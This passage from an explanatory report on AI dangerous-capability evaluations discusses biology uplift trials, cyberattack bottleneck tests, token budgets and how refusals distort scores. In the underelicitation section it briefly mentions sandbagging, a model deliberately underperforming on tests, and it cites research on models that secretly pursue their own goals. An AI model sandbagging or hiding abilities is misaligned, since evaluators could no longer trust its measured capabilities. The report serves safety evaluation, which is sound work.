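But tacit knowledge explains less than it first seemed to. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Before assembling DNA, participants had to choose suitable pieces and a method for joining them, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials, but many had also requested extra pieces and then used the wrong ones. By the last attempt, only 29 people were using both the right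 pieces and the right method, and 12 succeeded.

The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore 12 out of 29 (41 percent) instead of 12 out of 56 (21 percent). The 29 may have been more capable than the others, who might have failed in the laboratory even with the right choices. Still, the models often gave wrong advice, which held people back at a step that didn't require practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. Repeating the trial could therefore show more uplift even if novices' practical skill were no better.

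The trial also showed the opposite pattern. Models seemed to help participants grow cells, a task experts had expected to depend heavily on practical skill, by giving them usable step-by-step instructions. For DNA assembly, the model group requested materials sooner than the control group but was no more likely to request the right ones. An evaluation that measured only which materials participants chose would have missed the improvement in growing cells.

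This makes written plans an unreliable proxy for laboratory success, and the error can go in either direction. A mostly correct plan can score well even though one mistake in it would ruin the experiment. Anthropic's list of critical errors addresses this problem, but Anthropic emphasises that even a perfect plan could be hard to carry out. Models also tend to write at length, so their plans may seem more complete only because they include details that a person would have left out. OpenAI suspected that this had affected its completeness scores.

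However, people in a laboratory can learn from failure. Active Site's participants could attempt each task as often as they liked. Someone whose written plan contains two fatal errors might find and correct both after a few failed attempts, especially with a model's help. A flawed plan is therefore limited evidence that its author would eventually fail.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on attackers' lack of laboratory experience, because the simplest routes to misuse require only basic skills. Active Site's results partly support this, since more than half of the control group learned to grow cells without a teacher or a model. But only one in fifteen completed all three core tasks, so being able to learn separate skills doesn't mean most people could finish a project that needs several.

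### Participants are not attackers

A volunteer loses very little by failing, while a real attacker may be motivated enough to keep going for a year. Active Site's participants, mostly undergraduates, worked for up to 156 hours (about four weeks full-time) and weren't allowed to study the tasks at home. They attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, so low commitment wasn't an obvious problem, but attendance doesn't measure how hard they tried.

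Researchers can reward success, as Active Site did by paying participants a bonus for completing the protocol on top of their hourly pay. Zhang and colleagues paid most of the people who did their written tasks an hourly wage with no reward for good results. They saw this as a safeguard against cheating, because the control group had little to gain from secretly using AI. It also gave participants less reason to work hard. A trial with large prizes would need closer supervision, such as the proctors who watched the biologists' screens in OpenAI's trial. Even large prizes wouldn't reproduce an attacker's willingness to break the law or fear of being caught.

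Participants may also lack practice with the model. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training before dividing them into groups, but 40 percent of the model group never uploaded an image to a model. Participants who used the models more weren't significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. This suggests that more use alone wouldn't have helped much, though people who were struggling may have asked more questions, which could hide a benefit.

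Computer tasks provide stronger evidence that novices don't get everything they could from models. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often did better than novices who used them. On one set of molecular biology questions, models averaged 49 percent and novices with models averaged 25 percent. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write the laboratory plan by itself five times, and it averaged 4.0 critical errors, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it. Testing the model alone therefore helps check whether participants are lowering its performance. Longer training and recruiting people who already use models every day would also help.

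Some of these differences can make a trial overestimate the danger. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and the necessary supplies, which a real novice would have to obtain without attracting attention. Whether a trial overestimates or underestimates the risk depends on the attacker being considered.

Expert ratings can fill some of the gaps. Anthropic asked more than a dozen specialists to work with Mythos Preview on every stage of a biological or chemical attack. They rated its help from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches, to 4, for rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The median was 2, the score for saving an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. The experts covered more of the process than the uplift trials did, and their account of the model's weaknesses matched the graders' comments on the plans.

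However, ratings are more subjective than trial results and have no control group. Several experts thought the model helped most in the areas they knew least about. One warned that this might be an illusion, because people have trouble recognising errors outside their own field. A trial can check this by having other specialists grade the finished work.

### Trials and the pace of new models

Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. In a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the people who ran Active Site's trial says it took four people more than a year to set up. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The laboratory work ended in August 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026.

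*Principles and Guidelines* recommends keeping the same models throughout a trial. This makes the result easier to interpret but may leave participants with outdated models. Active Site instead gave participants new models from the three companies as they came out, including GPT-5 in August. This was closer to what a real attacker would do, but the result can't be attributed to any single model.

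METR's post proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests that developers run on every model. If novices did well in the laboratory with models that scored above a certain level on a benchmark, a similar score for a new model would be a warning. Researchers could test several models in each trial, because recruiting people and preparing the laboratory account for most of the cost. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $2.9 million for one well-known biology benchmark. A continuous trial that enrolled new participants as new models appeared could shorten the delay further.

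The benchmark link would need regular checking, since a new model might improve on computer questions without becoming more useful in a laboratory. Developers would also have to prepare safeguards before the results arrived, because safeguards can take months to build. The proposal also assumes that a developer can strengthen its safeguards after a worrying result. That is possible when people use the model through the developer's own service, but a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

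## Can tests of bottlenecks replace a full list or a full attack?

A laboratory trial can take longer than the time between two model releases, and nobody can list every way a model could contribute to harm. Many developers therefore use bottleneck assessments, which focus on the attack steps that experts think stop most actors.

In the hospital case, experts might say that many small groups can get into a network and find the patient records, but few can stop the hospital from restoring those records from backups. The team would then focus its tests on backups instead of testing all thirty cells or building a whole replica network. If every attack depends on preventing that restoration and the model can't help with it, the attack will fail however good the model is at everything else.

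### The weakest step sets the limit

Suppose that the group, with the model's help, has a 0.9 chance of getting into the network. Once inside, it has a 0.8 chance of reaching the records, and after that a 0.05 chance of disabling the backups. Its chance of doing all three is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.036

or 3.6 percent. Even if the model made it certain that the group would get in and reach the records, the figure would rise only to 5 percent. The overall chance can't be higher than the chance of the hardest step, so a team that has measured that step has an upper bound without testing anything else.

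Now suppose the group ignores the backups and threatens to publish the records instead, as many ransomware groups do. If that works half the time, the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36 percent. The model is the same, and the team's test of backups was accurate. The team's only mistake was assuming that the group had to disable them.

Even moderate doubt about this changes the estimate a lot. If the experts think there is a one-in-five chance that such a route exists, the expected figure is 0.8 × 3.6 + 0.2 × 36, or about 10 percent. Most of that comes from the possibility that the step isn't necessary, so the team would probably learn more by looking for other routes than by measuring the 0.05 more precisely.

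In fault tree terms, a true bottleneck belongs to every minimal cut set, so analysts need to know all the routes to the harm to establish that something is a bottleneck. A bottleneck assessment therefore still depends on a complete list, though a list of routes is much shorter than a list of everything a model might do. Overlooking one route can also be more serious than overlooking one failure mode in a coverage test, because it can overturn the assessment's whole conclusion, whereas the coverage test's other results would still stand.

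The 0.05 also has to be the group's chance of success over the whole project. If it is the chance for a single try, a group that can make 14 independent tries is more likely than not to succeed at least once. Retrying a computer attack often takes little effort, although each failure may alert the security staff.

Finally, a step is a bottleneck only if neither the actor nor the model can do it. A model's inability to write malware, for example, won't stop criminals who write their own. Testers therefore need an actor profile even if nobody plays the attacker.

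### What a failed test proves

Testers usually have to measure a bottleneck with a proxy task. Failing the proxy shows that a model lacks the real ability only if every model with that ability would pass. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) relies on this kind of link in its argument about cyberattacks, and derives its proxy tasks from descriptions of how an attack could happen.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies similar reasoning to multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry. It describes the kind of information they test as necessary but not sufficient for helping an attacker. A low score is therefore somewhat reassuring, but a high score alone is little evidence that the model could help an attacker.

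A proxy task for ruling out danger should be no harder than the real step, because a model might fail a quiz on obscure facts and still give useful practical advice. Failure on an easier task is stronger evidence that the model can't do the real step, but easier tasks also produce more false alarms, which the developer must investigate with more realistic tests.

A bottleneck test also needs a pass mark. The Frontier Model Forum describes a common approach in biology, where testers compare a novice using the model with an expert who has a doctorate. If the novice does much worse on the key technical tasks, testers can take this as evidence that the bottleneck remains. This assumes that the risk becomes unacceptable only when the novice performs near expert level. A developer can check this assumption by using a threat simulation to see what score on the bottleneck test corresponds to success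 in a more realistic setting.

### Google DeepMind's map of cyberattacks

Google DeepMind published a detailed version of this approach in 2025. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, started with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. They also used a large collection of other cyber incidents. From these they chose seven types of attack, giving priority to those with a high estimated likelihood and impact:

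- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a service with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page

They divided attacks into the seven phases of the Cyberattack Chain, a standard model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. With seven types of attack, this makes a grid of 49 cells, much like the hospital team's.

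Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues argue that AI is dangerous in this field mainly because it could make expensive phases of an attack cheap. They compare their collection of attacks to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. Evaluators would track how much AI lowers the cost of each phase and update the collection as attacks change.

To find out which phases of an attack are expensive, the researchers selected thirteen very damaging attacks since 2010, including WannaCry, SolarWinds and the Equifax breach. Ten offensive security experts at Google estimated the working days and money needed to repeat each phase without AI. A second expert reviewed or independently estimated every case. The researchers converted the days into dollars and defined a bottleneck as any phase that accounted for at least 10 percent of an attack's total cost.

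| Phase | What the attacker does | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learns about the target | 19% | 7 |
| Weaponization | Prepares the tools | 36% | 9 |
| Delivery | Gets the tools to the target | 8% | 4 |
| Exploitation | Uses a weakness to break in | 10% | 4 |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 3% | 2 |
| Command and control | Directs the compromised machines | 6% | 3 |
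| Actions on objectives | Steals data or does damage | 18% | 5 |

One very expensive attack, SolarWinds, accounts for much of the last figure. Without it, the share falls from 18 to 11 percent.

A bottleneck in this table is an expensive phase, not necessarily a step that stops most actors. If AI did all the weaponization for free, an average attack would cost 36 percent less, and the same budget would pay for about 56 percent more attacks. Doing the same for installation would save only 3 percent. But a cheap phase can be impossible for a beginner, and the survey couldn't show this because it assumed that the attacker was a security expert of median skill at Google. The hospital criminals might fail completely at something that takes such an expert two days.

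The cost analysis is therefore more useful for estimating how much AI would save a competent attacker than for deciding whether a novice could attack at all. Defenders can also use it to estimate where stronger protection would raise an attacker's costs the most.

### Fifty challenges and an early model

The researchers then took 50 challenges from the private library of Pattern Labs, the testing company now called Irregular. Some required the model to find and exploit flaws, some to avoid detection, and some to pursue a broader goal in a simulated network. The challenges were unpublished, so the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

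They tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could issue 30 commands in each attempt. It solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both of the trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. (The paper's introduction instead gives a total of 12, with none of the hard ones solved.) Its success rate varied widely by skill:

- operational security, which means staying hidden: 40 percent
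- malware development: 30 percent
- gathering information: 11 percent
- exploiting vulnerabilities: 6 percent

The model often made small errors in its commands, which were especially damaging in long tasks. It also fell back on generic strategies or kept trying minor variations of failed approaches. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues concluded that it couldn't carry out a whole attack or significantly assist with a high-impact one.

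These results are now out of date, since models in 2026 have completed entire simulated attacks. A more lasting finding is that evaluators had paid too little attention to evasion and to keeping a foothold in a network. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best at operational security, which the researchers associate mainly with installation and with command and control. Those two phases made up only about a tenth of the cost in the expert survey, so skill there would save an expert little. That skill could matter much more to a novice whom security staff would otherwise catch.

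The framework contains elements of both designs. The grid of attack types and phases and the separate challenges for each skill come from exhaustive coverage. The records of real attackers, the reconstructions of past attacks and the simulated networks come from adversary emulation. But the model works alone, and none of the tests gives an attacker a specified level of skill, a budget and a deadline. The researchers suggest that security teams use the results to plan more realistic imitations of attackers who have AI.

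A model can do well on separate steps of an attack and still fail to complete a whole one. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the same 12 hard challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, but none of 13 new challenges that required a complete attack.

The way Google counts successes may be part of the explanation. It makes between 10 and 200 attempts at a challenge and counts the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds. With 200 attempts, a model that succeeds 1.5 percent of the time has a 95 percent chance of solving the challenge. If an attack needed four such steps in a row, with one try at each, the model would complete it about once in 20 million attempts. A model that could retry each step would do much better. The new challenges were also meant to be harder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the difficulty of joining steps together. Even so,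 the comparison is a good reason to treat success on bottleneck tests as a warning and then test a whole attack, as Google did.

### Drawing the attack as a graph

A chain of steps is too simple a model of many attacks, because one skill may help with several steps and one step may have several alternatives. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general structure. The paper, led by the testing organisation Apollo Research, is about models that secretly pursue their own goals, but its account of capability testing also applies to misuse.

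Evaluators draw a directed acyclic graph, in which each node is a capability, each arrow shows that one capability depends on or influences another, and the arrows can't form a loop. They then choose and run tasks that measure the capabilities, and estimate the probability that the model can do each task. They combine these estimates into the probability that the model has the dangerous capability at the top of the graph.

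In the hospital graph, skill at finding software flaws might help the criminals both enter the network and move around inside it. Suppose each step has a 0.3 chance of success, so the chance of both succeeding is 0.09. If a new model improves that one skill enough to double both chances, the combined chance rises to 0.36, four times as high. Evaluators who list the steps as if they were unrelated could miss this increase.

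At every junction, evaluators have to decide whether the criminals need just one of the options or all of them, because the arrows alone don't determine how to combine the probabilities. If two independent options each work half the time, the criminals succeed 75 percent of the time if either is enough and 25 percent of the time if they need both. Making this decision would also show evaluators whether a supposed bottleneck has an alternative.

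Balesni and colleagues set out four assumptions behind a claim that a model lacks the dangerous capability:

- The graph includes every relevant capability.
- The tasks cover every capability in the graph, or poor results on the tested ones reliably predict poor results on the rest.
- The tasks are realistic enough to predict what the model would do in use.
- The testers have drawn out close to the model's full ability.

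A bottleneck assessment relaxes the second assumption. If every path to the top passes through one capability and the model clearly lacks it, testers can leave the rest of the graph untested. But they depend even more on the first assumption, since a missing node could be a way around the bottleneck. Balesni and colleagues point out that no agreed procedure exists for making sure a graph is complete. They also note that evaluators usually don't draw the graph or assign explicit probabilities, so outsiders may be unable to see which steps the evaluators considered necessary.

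A later paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), breaks plausible paths from a model's capability to real harm into measurable steps, estimates each step numerically, and applies the method to cyberattacks. Evaluators can then see which estimate is the most uncertain and choose their next test accordingly. In the hospital example, they would examine whether the criminals could succeed without disabling the backups.

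### Wrong bottlenecks, new tools and combined models

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that experts may pick the wrong bottleneck. It gives the example of coming up with an idea for a new biological threat, which experts agree is a bottleneck. A model that fails to produce such ideas could still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested.

In Active Site's laboratory trial, models seemed to help novices grow cells, a step where experts had expected practical skill to be the obstacle. An assessment that relied on that expectation might have tested the wrong step.

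A result can also become outdated without any change to the model, because a model that fails a bottleneck test today may pass with tools that appear after its release. The Forum suggests leaving a safety margin or setting an expiry date for the result. All evaluations have this problem, but a conclusion that rests on one failed step is especially fragile because a single new tool could reverse it.

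Testers usually assess one model at a time, but an attacker can use several. Suppose an attack has two steps, planning and execution. One model succeeds at planning 90 percent of the time and at execution 5 percent of the time, and for another model these rates are reversed. Either model alone would complete the attack 4.5 percent of the time, but an attacker who used each for its stronger step would succeed 81 percent of the time. Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025), in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, say only that the models of that time were unlikely to give attackers breakthrough capabilities "in isolation". A developer could account for combinations by scoring each step with the best result from any model the attacker could obtain. This estimate would be cautious, because handing work from one model to another can introduce new errors.

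### What the shortcut saves

Bottleneck tests are fast and cheap enough to run on many models because testers can reuse the challenges and automate most of the runs. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues report 1,270 separate attempts for one early model, far more than any trial with human participants could include. In biology, testing the steps separately is also safer.

The results are also easy to compare. Google could see progress between two generations of models because both attempted the same 12 hard challenges. Two human trials are much harder to compare if the participants had different skills or different amounts of time. The Frontier Model Forum considers wider access and comparability across the industry to be important advantages of the method. A test that shows which bottleneck a model has removed can also help a developer decide where to add safeguards.

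Irregular observes that tests with known solutions are repeatable but cover only routes that somebody planted or documented. They are therefore least likely to reveal an unexpected route, which is the greatest threat to the argument from bottlenecks. These tests also become less useful as models improve. The Frontier Model Forum reports that Anthropic's Mythos has completed every task in Cybench, a widely used set of cyber challenges, so that benchmark can no longer show that a model this strong lacks a skill.

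For cyber risks, the Frontier Model Forum recommends testing whether a model does significantly better than other available resources at five tasks:

- planning an attack
- discovering a previously unknown flaw and a way to exploit it
- developing complex malware
- gaining greater access inside a system
- carrying out an autonomous attack on a well-protected target

The Forum says testers should consider these capabilities together because they can reinforce one another. The last task is a whole attack, so the list includes a form of threat simulation as well as tests of bottlenecks.

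A bottleneck assessment can reasonably replace a full attack when the model clearly fails at a step with no known alternative. The case for this is much weaker when the model comes close to passing or the experts disagree about the step. An occasional full simulation can show whether the experts' map is still accurate. If the hospital recruits get stuck at a different step or find a way around the backups, the team needs to revise the map before relying on the backup test for the next model.

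## How does each design deal with underelicitation?

If a model fails to disable the hospital's backups, it may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but not have shown it in the test. Evaluators call a result underelicited when it is lower than what the model could achieve when used by the actor they worry about. This problem affects every design, but it affects bottleneck tests most because their conclusion can rest on one failure.

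Underelicitation has three main causes. The testers may have put in too little effort, giving the model poor tools, too few attempts or too small a budget. The model may have refused some tasks, so its score partly measures its caution. Or it may have sandbagged, meaning it deliberately underperformed. A bigger budget can make up for too little effort, but it does little about refusals and may do nothing about sandbagging.

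### How repeated attempts change the result

Suppose the model has a 2 percent chance of disabling the backups each time it tries. A tester who runs it ten times will probably see only failures, since the chance of that is 0.98^10, or 82 percent. An attacker who runs it 100 times will probably succeed at least once:

1 − 0.98^100 = 0.87

How often attackers can try depends partly on how much money they have. At the price of the fastest success on AISI's hardest range, $2,000 would buy 40 runs. With that many runs, the hospital criminals' chance of succeeding at least once would be 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55 percent.

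The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose instead that the 2 percent is an average over many hospital networks, and that the model succeeds 20 percent of the time on one network in ten and never on the others. A hundred attempts on a vulnerable network would almost certainly include at least one success, but the chance for a network picked at random would be about 10 percent, not 87 percent. Testers can distinguish these situations by making many attempts on each of several networks and reporting each network's results separately.

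The attacker also has to recognise success. In the hospital case, an intruder can easily check whether the backups still work, but it is much harder to tell whether a laboratory protocol would work. If the model writes 100 protocols and two would work, a person who can't tell which two and has the time and supplies to try only one still has a 2 percent chance of picking one that works.

Each failed attempt may also carry a risk, say 5 percent, that the hospital's security staff notice and shut the criminals out. The criminals' chance of succeeding before that happens is then 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05), or 29 percent, even with unlimited runs.

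These conditions affect which score is appropriate. Google counts a challenge as solved if any of k attempts succeeds (pass@k), which suits an attacker who can recognise success and retry easily. The average success rate suits an attacker who gets a single chance. The choice can change the score substantially. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skill, then recalculated it to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72.

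### How long each attempt should last

A test can also underestimate a model by stopping each attempt too early. Testers usually limit the tokens per attempt, and AISI explains that a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. A capped test is therefore most likely to underrate a model on the tasks that most resemble a whole attack. No model that AISI tested could finish The Last Ones, its 32-step attack on a company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

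The effect extends beyond one range. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI's study with Irregular, concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives figures from AISI's later work. For about 8 percent of the cyber tasks, models succeeded only with budgets above 10 million tokens, and some of those tasks took 50 million. On software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased success rates by about 25 percent.

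*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two AISI ranges. Each tenfold increase in tokens improved performance by roughly the same amount, with no observed plateau. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent and required no special skill from the person running the model.

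If results keep rising like this, there is no fixed ceiling, and testers can only measure what the model does at a given budget. But each further improvement costs ten times as much as the last, so an attacker's budget still sets a practical limit.

### Gaps that other testers exposed

Outsiders can rarely check how well a developer has elicited its own model. But in a few early cases, two teams tested models on the same tasks and got very different results.

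In early 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, and reported a score of 0.24, compared with 0.21 for the older Sonnet 3.6. METR had already obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. METR's score for Sonnet 3.6 was therefore 0.30 higher than Anthropic's, a gap ten times the improvement that Anthropic measured between the two models. A reader who saw only Anthropic's figures would have thought that both models were weak and that little had changed.

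The gap was even larger for some of Meta's early cyber tests. Google security researchers repeated them but gave the model a debugger and other tools that a human analyst would use. On one set of tasks, the success rate rose from 5 to 100 percent. The tasks were far simpler than a real attack, so this didn't mean the model was dangerous. But Meta had treated low scores as evidence that models lacked these skills, when the scores mostly reflected how it had run the tests.

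Both cases are old, and neither shows how large the gap is for a current model. But they show that a low score is weak evidence of low capability unless the testers also describe how hard they tried to elicit it.

### Elicitation as an experiment

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. AISI found that its teams' methods were inconsistent and didn't transfer well between models and tasks, so it wrote a common checklist.

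Under the checklist, researchers treat each new technique as an experiment. They begin with a baseline, so that they can tell whether the technique helps, and decide what kind of analysis they will do. They then run a small pilot study and fix any glaring failures before the main run. For example, a model might misread a tool's output and give up on a task it could otherwise do. Researchers report both the techniques that worked and those that failed, so that colleagues don't waste time on the failures.

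A tester who keeps adjusting prompts until the score goes up can also end up with a score that is too high. The prompts may fit the quirks of those particular questions and not work on others. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls tuning and testing on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets:

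- two to five tasks for trying things out by hand
- 70 to 80 percent of the tasks for tuning prompts and settings
- 20 to 30 percent for the final measurement, which testers don't look at until they have finished tuning

The percentages are only a starting point, because the number of tasks in each set matters more than its share of the suite. A suite of 100 tasks would leave about 25 for the final measurement. A score of 50 percent on 25 tasks has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

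This advice is much easier to follow in a coverage evaluation, which may have thousands of tasks, than in an adversary emulation built around one replica hospital. If the emulation team improves the model's software on that replica until an attack succeeds, it can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to another hospital. The team could build a second network and reserve it for the final test, but that is expensive. Some rehearsal is realistic because criminals can practise on ordinary office software, though they usually can't practise on a copy of their target.

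The network also asks evaluators to record every setting they tried and whether the safeguards were on. Even the company that hosts a model can affect its score, for instance by running a compressed version. A simple precaution is to compare a few early results with those published by the developer or other testers, and investigate any large difference.

### A ceiling for every task or a limit for one attacker

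The two designs set different standards for how much elicitation is enough. A coverage evaluation aims to find the best the model can do on every item in its list, no matter who is using the model. An adversary emulation only needs to find what the chosen actor could get from the model.

Covering every item leaves little effort for each one. Suppose the hospital team can use three billion tokens. It could write 40 tasks for each of the grid's thirty cells and run each task once with 2.5 million tokens. Or it could make 30 attempts on the replica network with 100 million tokens each. The grid could miss any skill that appears only in long runs or once in many tries. Even ten failures in ten attempts at one item are consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a success rate of up to 26 percent per attempt.

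A small budget isn't always a problem. AISI runs its suite of short cyber tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all the longest ones. These tasks had become too easy to reveal the models' limits, so more tokens would have added little. Coverage testers can save money by first running every item on a small budget, then giving more attempts and tokens to the items where the model partly succeeds. This helps with skills the model shows occasionally, but not with those that don't appear at all in a short run.

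The emulation team can tell more easily when to stop. Once it has spent as much as the criminals could and used every technique they could plausibly use, any further effort would emulate a different attacker. In *A structured protocol*, AISI notes that malicious actors differ in their ability to apply elicitation techniques, their expertise in writing good prompts and judging the answers, and the computing they can pay for. Testers can match each of these to the actor profile.

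The result is then only as good as the profile. If the profile describes a criminal group with one weak programmer, the team might leave out elaborate software that the group could download. Using a larger token budget takes hardly any skill, so a profile that limits the attackers' expertise shouldn't automatically limit their token budget.

In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Josh Clymer distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what people could achieve by prompting the model, giving it tools or retraining it. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what the model itself might do on real inputs, which could bring out abilities it didn't show in the test. In both cases, the developer tests a stand-in that is at least as dangerous as what it can't test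 directly.

A red team stands in for human attackers, and the argument depends on how its labour and skill compare with theirs. In Clymer's example, a team of 100 full-time contractors would probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might use the model and be more skilled. If researchers later publish better methods, the red team can learn them as easily as the terrorists can, but it has to repeat its tests from time to time to account for them. Once anyone can download the model, the red team has to compete with everyone who might improve it, and Clymer doubts that any team could stand in for the whole research community.

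Adversary emulation is mainly a form of human-bounding elicitation. The red team has to match the actor described in the profile. But if the model hides an ability from everyone, even an excellent red team may not find it, so emulation alone doesn't establish an upper bound on what the model could do under other conditions. Broad coverage doesn't establish one either, though it gives testers more chances to notice something odd.

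### The dispute over a million tokens

A disagreement about one of Anthropic's tests in 2026 shows how much the choice of standard matters. Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could do the work of scarce experts in designing biological sequences. In the test, the model receives a set of RNA sequences with a measured score for each, but isn't told what the score represents. The model must then predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score as high as possible.

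Dyno Therapeutics, the biotechnology company that developed the task with Anthropic, has given it to 57 people since 2018, drawn from the most skilled specialists in the American job market. They were to spend at most two or three hours on it. According to Anthropic, the model got two hours for running its tools, a graphics processor and one million tokens. It made eight attempts. Its average score was higher than those of three quarters of the people on both prediction and design, which met the lower of two thresholds Anthropic had set in advance. One of the eight attempts beat the best human at prediction.

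Outside critics argued that the budget of a million tokens was too small. They estimated that the tokens cost $50, while the human participants' time was worth at least $300 at a suitable researcher's pay of $150 to $250 an hour. They estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources in total. The model hadn't reached the top of the scale, and bigger budgets had greatly improved performance on other difficult tasks. The critics wanted Anthropic to raise the limit, show how the score changed with the budget, or explain why a million tokens was enough.

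Anthropic's limit makes sense for testing whether a model can match a specialist in one sitting, since both sides get about two hours. But the test informs a threshold about a well-resourced team trying to replace a leading expert, and such a team would spend more than $50. If the test is meant to show what those attackers could get from the model, the critics are right that the budget needs a better justification.

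Anthropic ran a second version with two million tokens and 24 hours for running tools, and also gave the model eight reports from earlier attempts by Claude Mythos Preview, with their scores. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. This suggests that the first version hadn't shown everything the model could do, but not how much of the gain came from the extra tokens, because the earlier reports could also explain it. Running the same task at several token budgets, with nothing else changed, would show that.

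Anthropic's thresholds use the average of the eight attempts, but a real team could keep the best attempt if it could recognise it. The team could check each attempt's predictions against measured sequences it had set aside, but it would have to make and measure new designs in a laboratory.

The dispute is fairly narrow. The critics agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably didn't cross the threshold, and Anthropic based that conclusion mostly on weaknesses that experts found in the model's ideas and judgment.

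### When a refusal looks like inability

Refusals cause a different kind of error, because the model may know the answer and not give it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1. Both answered 70 to 75 percent of a set of multiple-choice chemistry questions correctly, and the questions were harmless enough that they almost never refused. The researchers then had a model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, and kept 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. GPT-4o complied with about half of these, but o1 with only 10 to 15 percent. A tester who used only the 39 requests and counted every refusal as a failure would have concluded that o1 knew far less than GPT-4o.

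The usual remedy is to test a helpful-only model. Bowen and colleagues retrained models from Meta's Llama 3 family to comply with harmful requests. The retrained models refused much less often and kept their accuracy on the chemistry questions. This suggests that developers can remove refusals without losing the knowledge they want to measure, at least if multiple-choice questions measure it well.

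Helpful-only models sometimes still refuse requests, and they can be less capable than the ordinary version. Bowen and colleagues point out that models Meta described as having no guardrails still refused some cyber tasks. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 for its expert red-teaming and found that it occasionally refused or underperformed on biology tasks. Anthropic suspects this version also had worse scientific judgment than the released one, but saw similar weaknesses in both and thinks its overall conclusions hold.

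OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the ordinary model with a helpful-only version. On a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, the ordinary model scored 0.40 and the helpful-only one 0.35. On a test of predicting whether viruses can enter cells, the helpful-only model did better, scoring 0.45 to the ordinary model's 0.42. These differences are small and could be due to chance. OpenAI sensibly tested both versions and used the higher score.

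When OpenAI tests an ordinary model on biology questions, it also calculates what the score would be if every refusal were a correct answer. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, so the adjustment made a considerable difference:

| Test | Score with refusals as failures | Score with refusals as successes | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
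| Troubleshooting of published laboratory protocols | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| Troubleshooting of unpublished laboratory protocols | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

The adjustment changed the outcome only for tacit knowledge, where it raised the score above the threshold. That test has 60 questions, so the percentages correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or evasive answers, and 6 wrong answers. The adjustment counts all 16 as correct, which is deliberately pessimistic.

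SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, instead leaves refused questions out of the score. By that method, the tacit knowledge score would be 38 out of 44, or 86 percent, still above the threshold. Leaving refusals out works well if the refused questions are about as difficult as the others. If a model mainly refuses questions that are easy for it, this method underestimates its ability. OpenAI's method avoids that problem, but a model that refused everything would score 100 percent, so the adjusted score becomes less informative as refusals increase.

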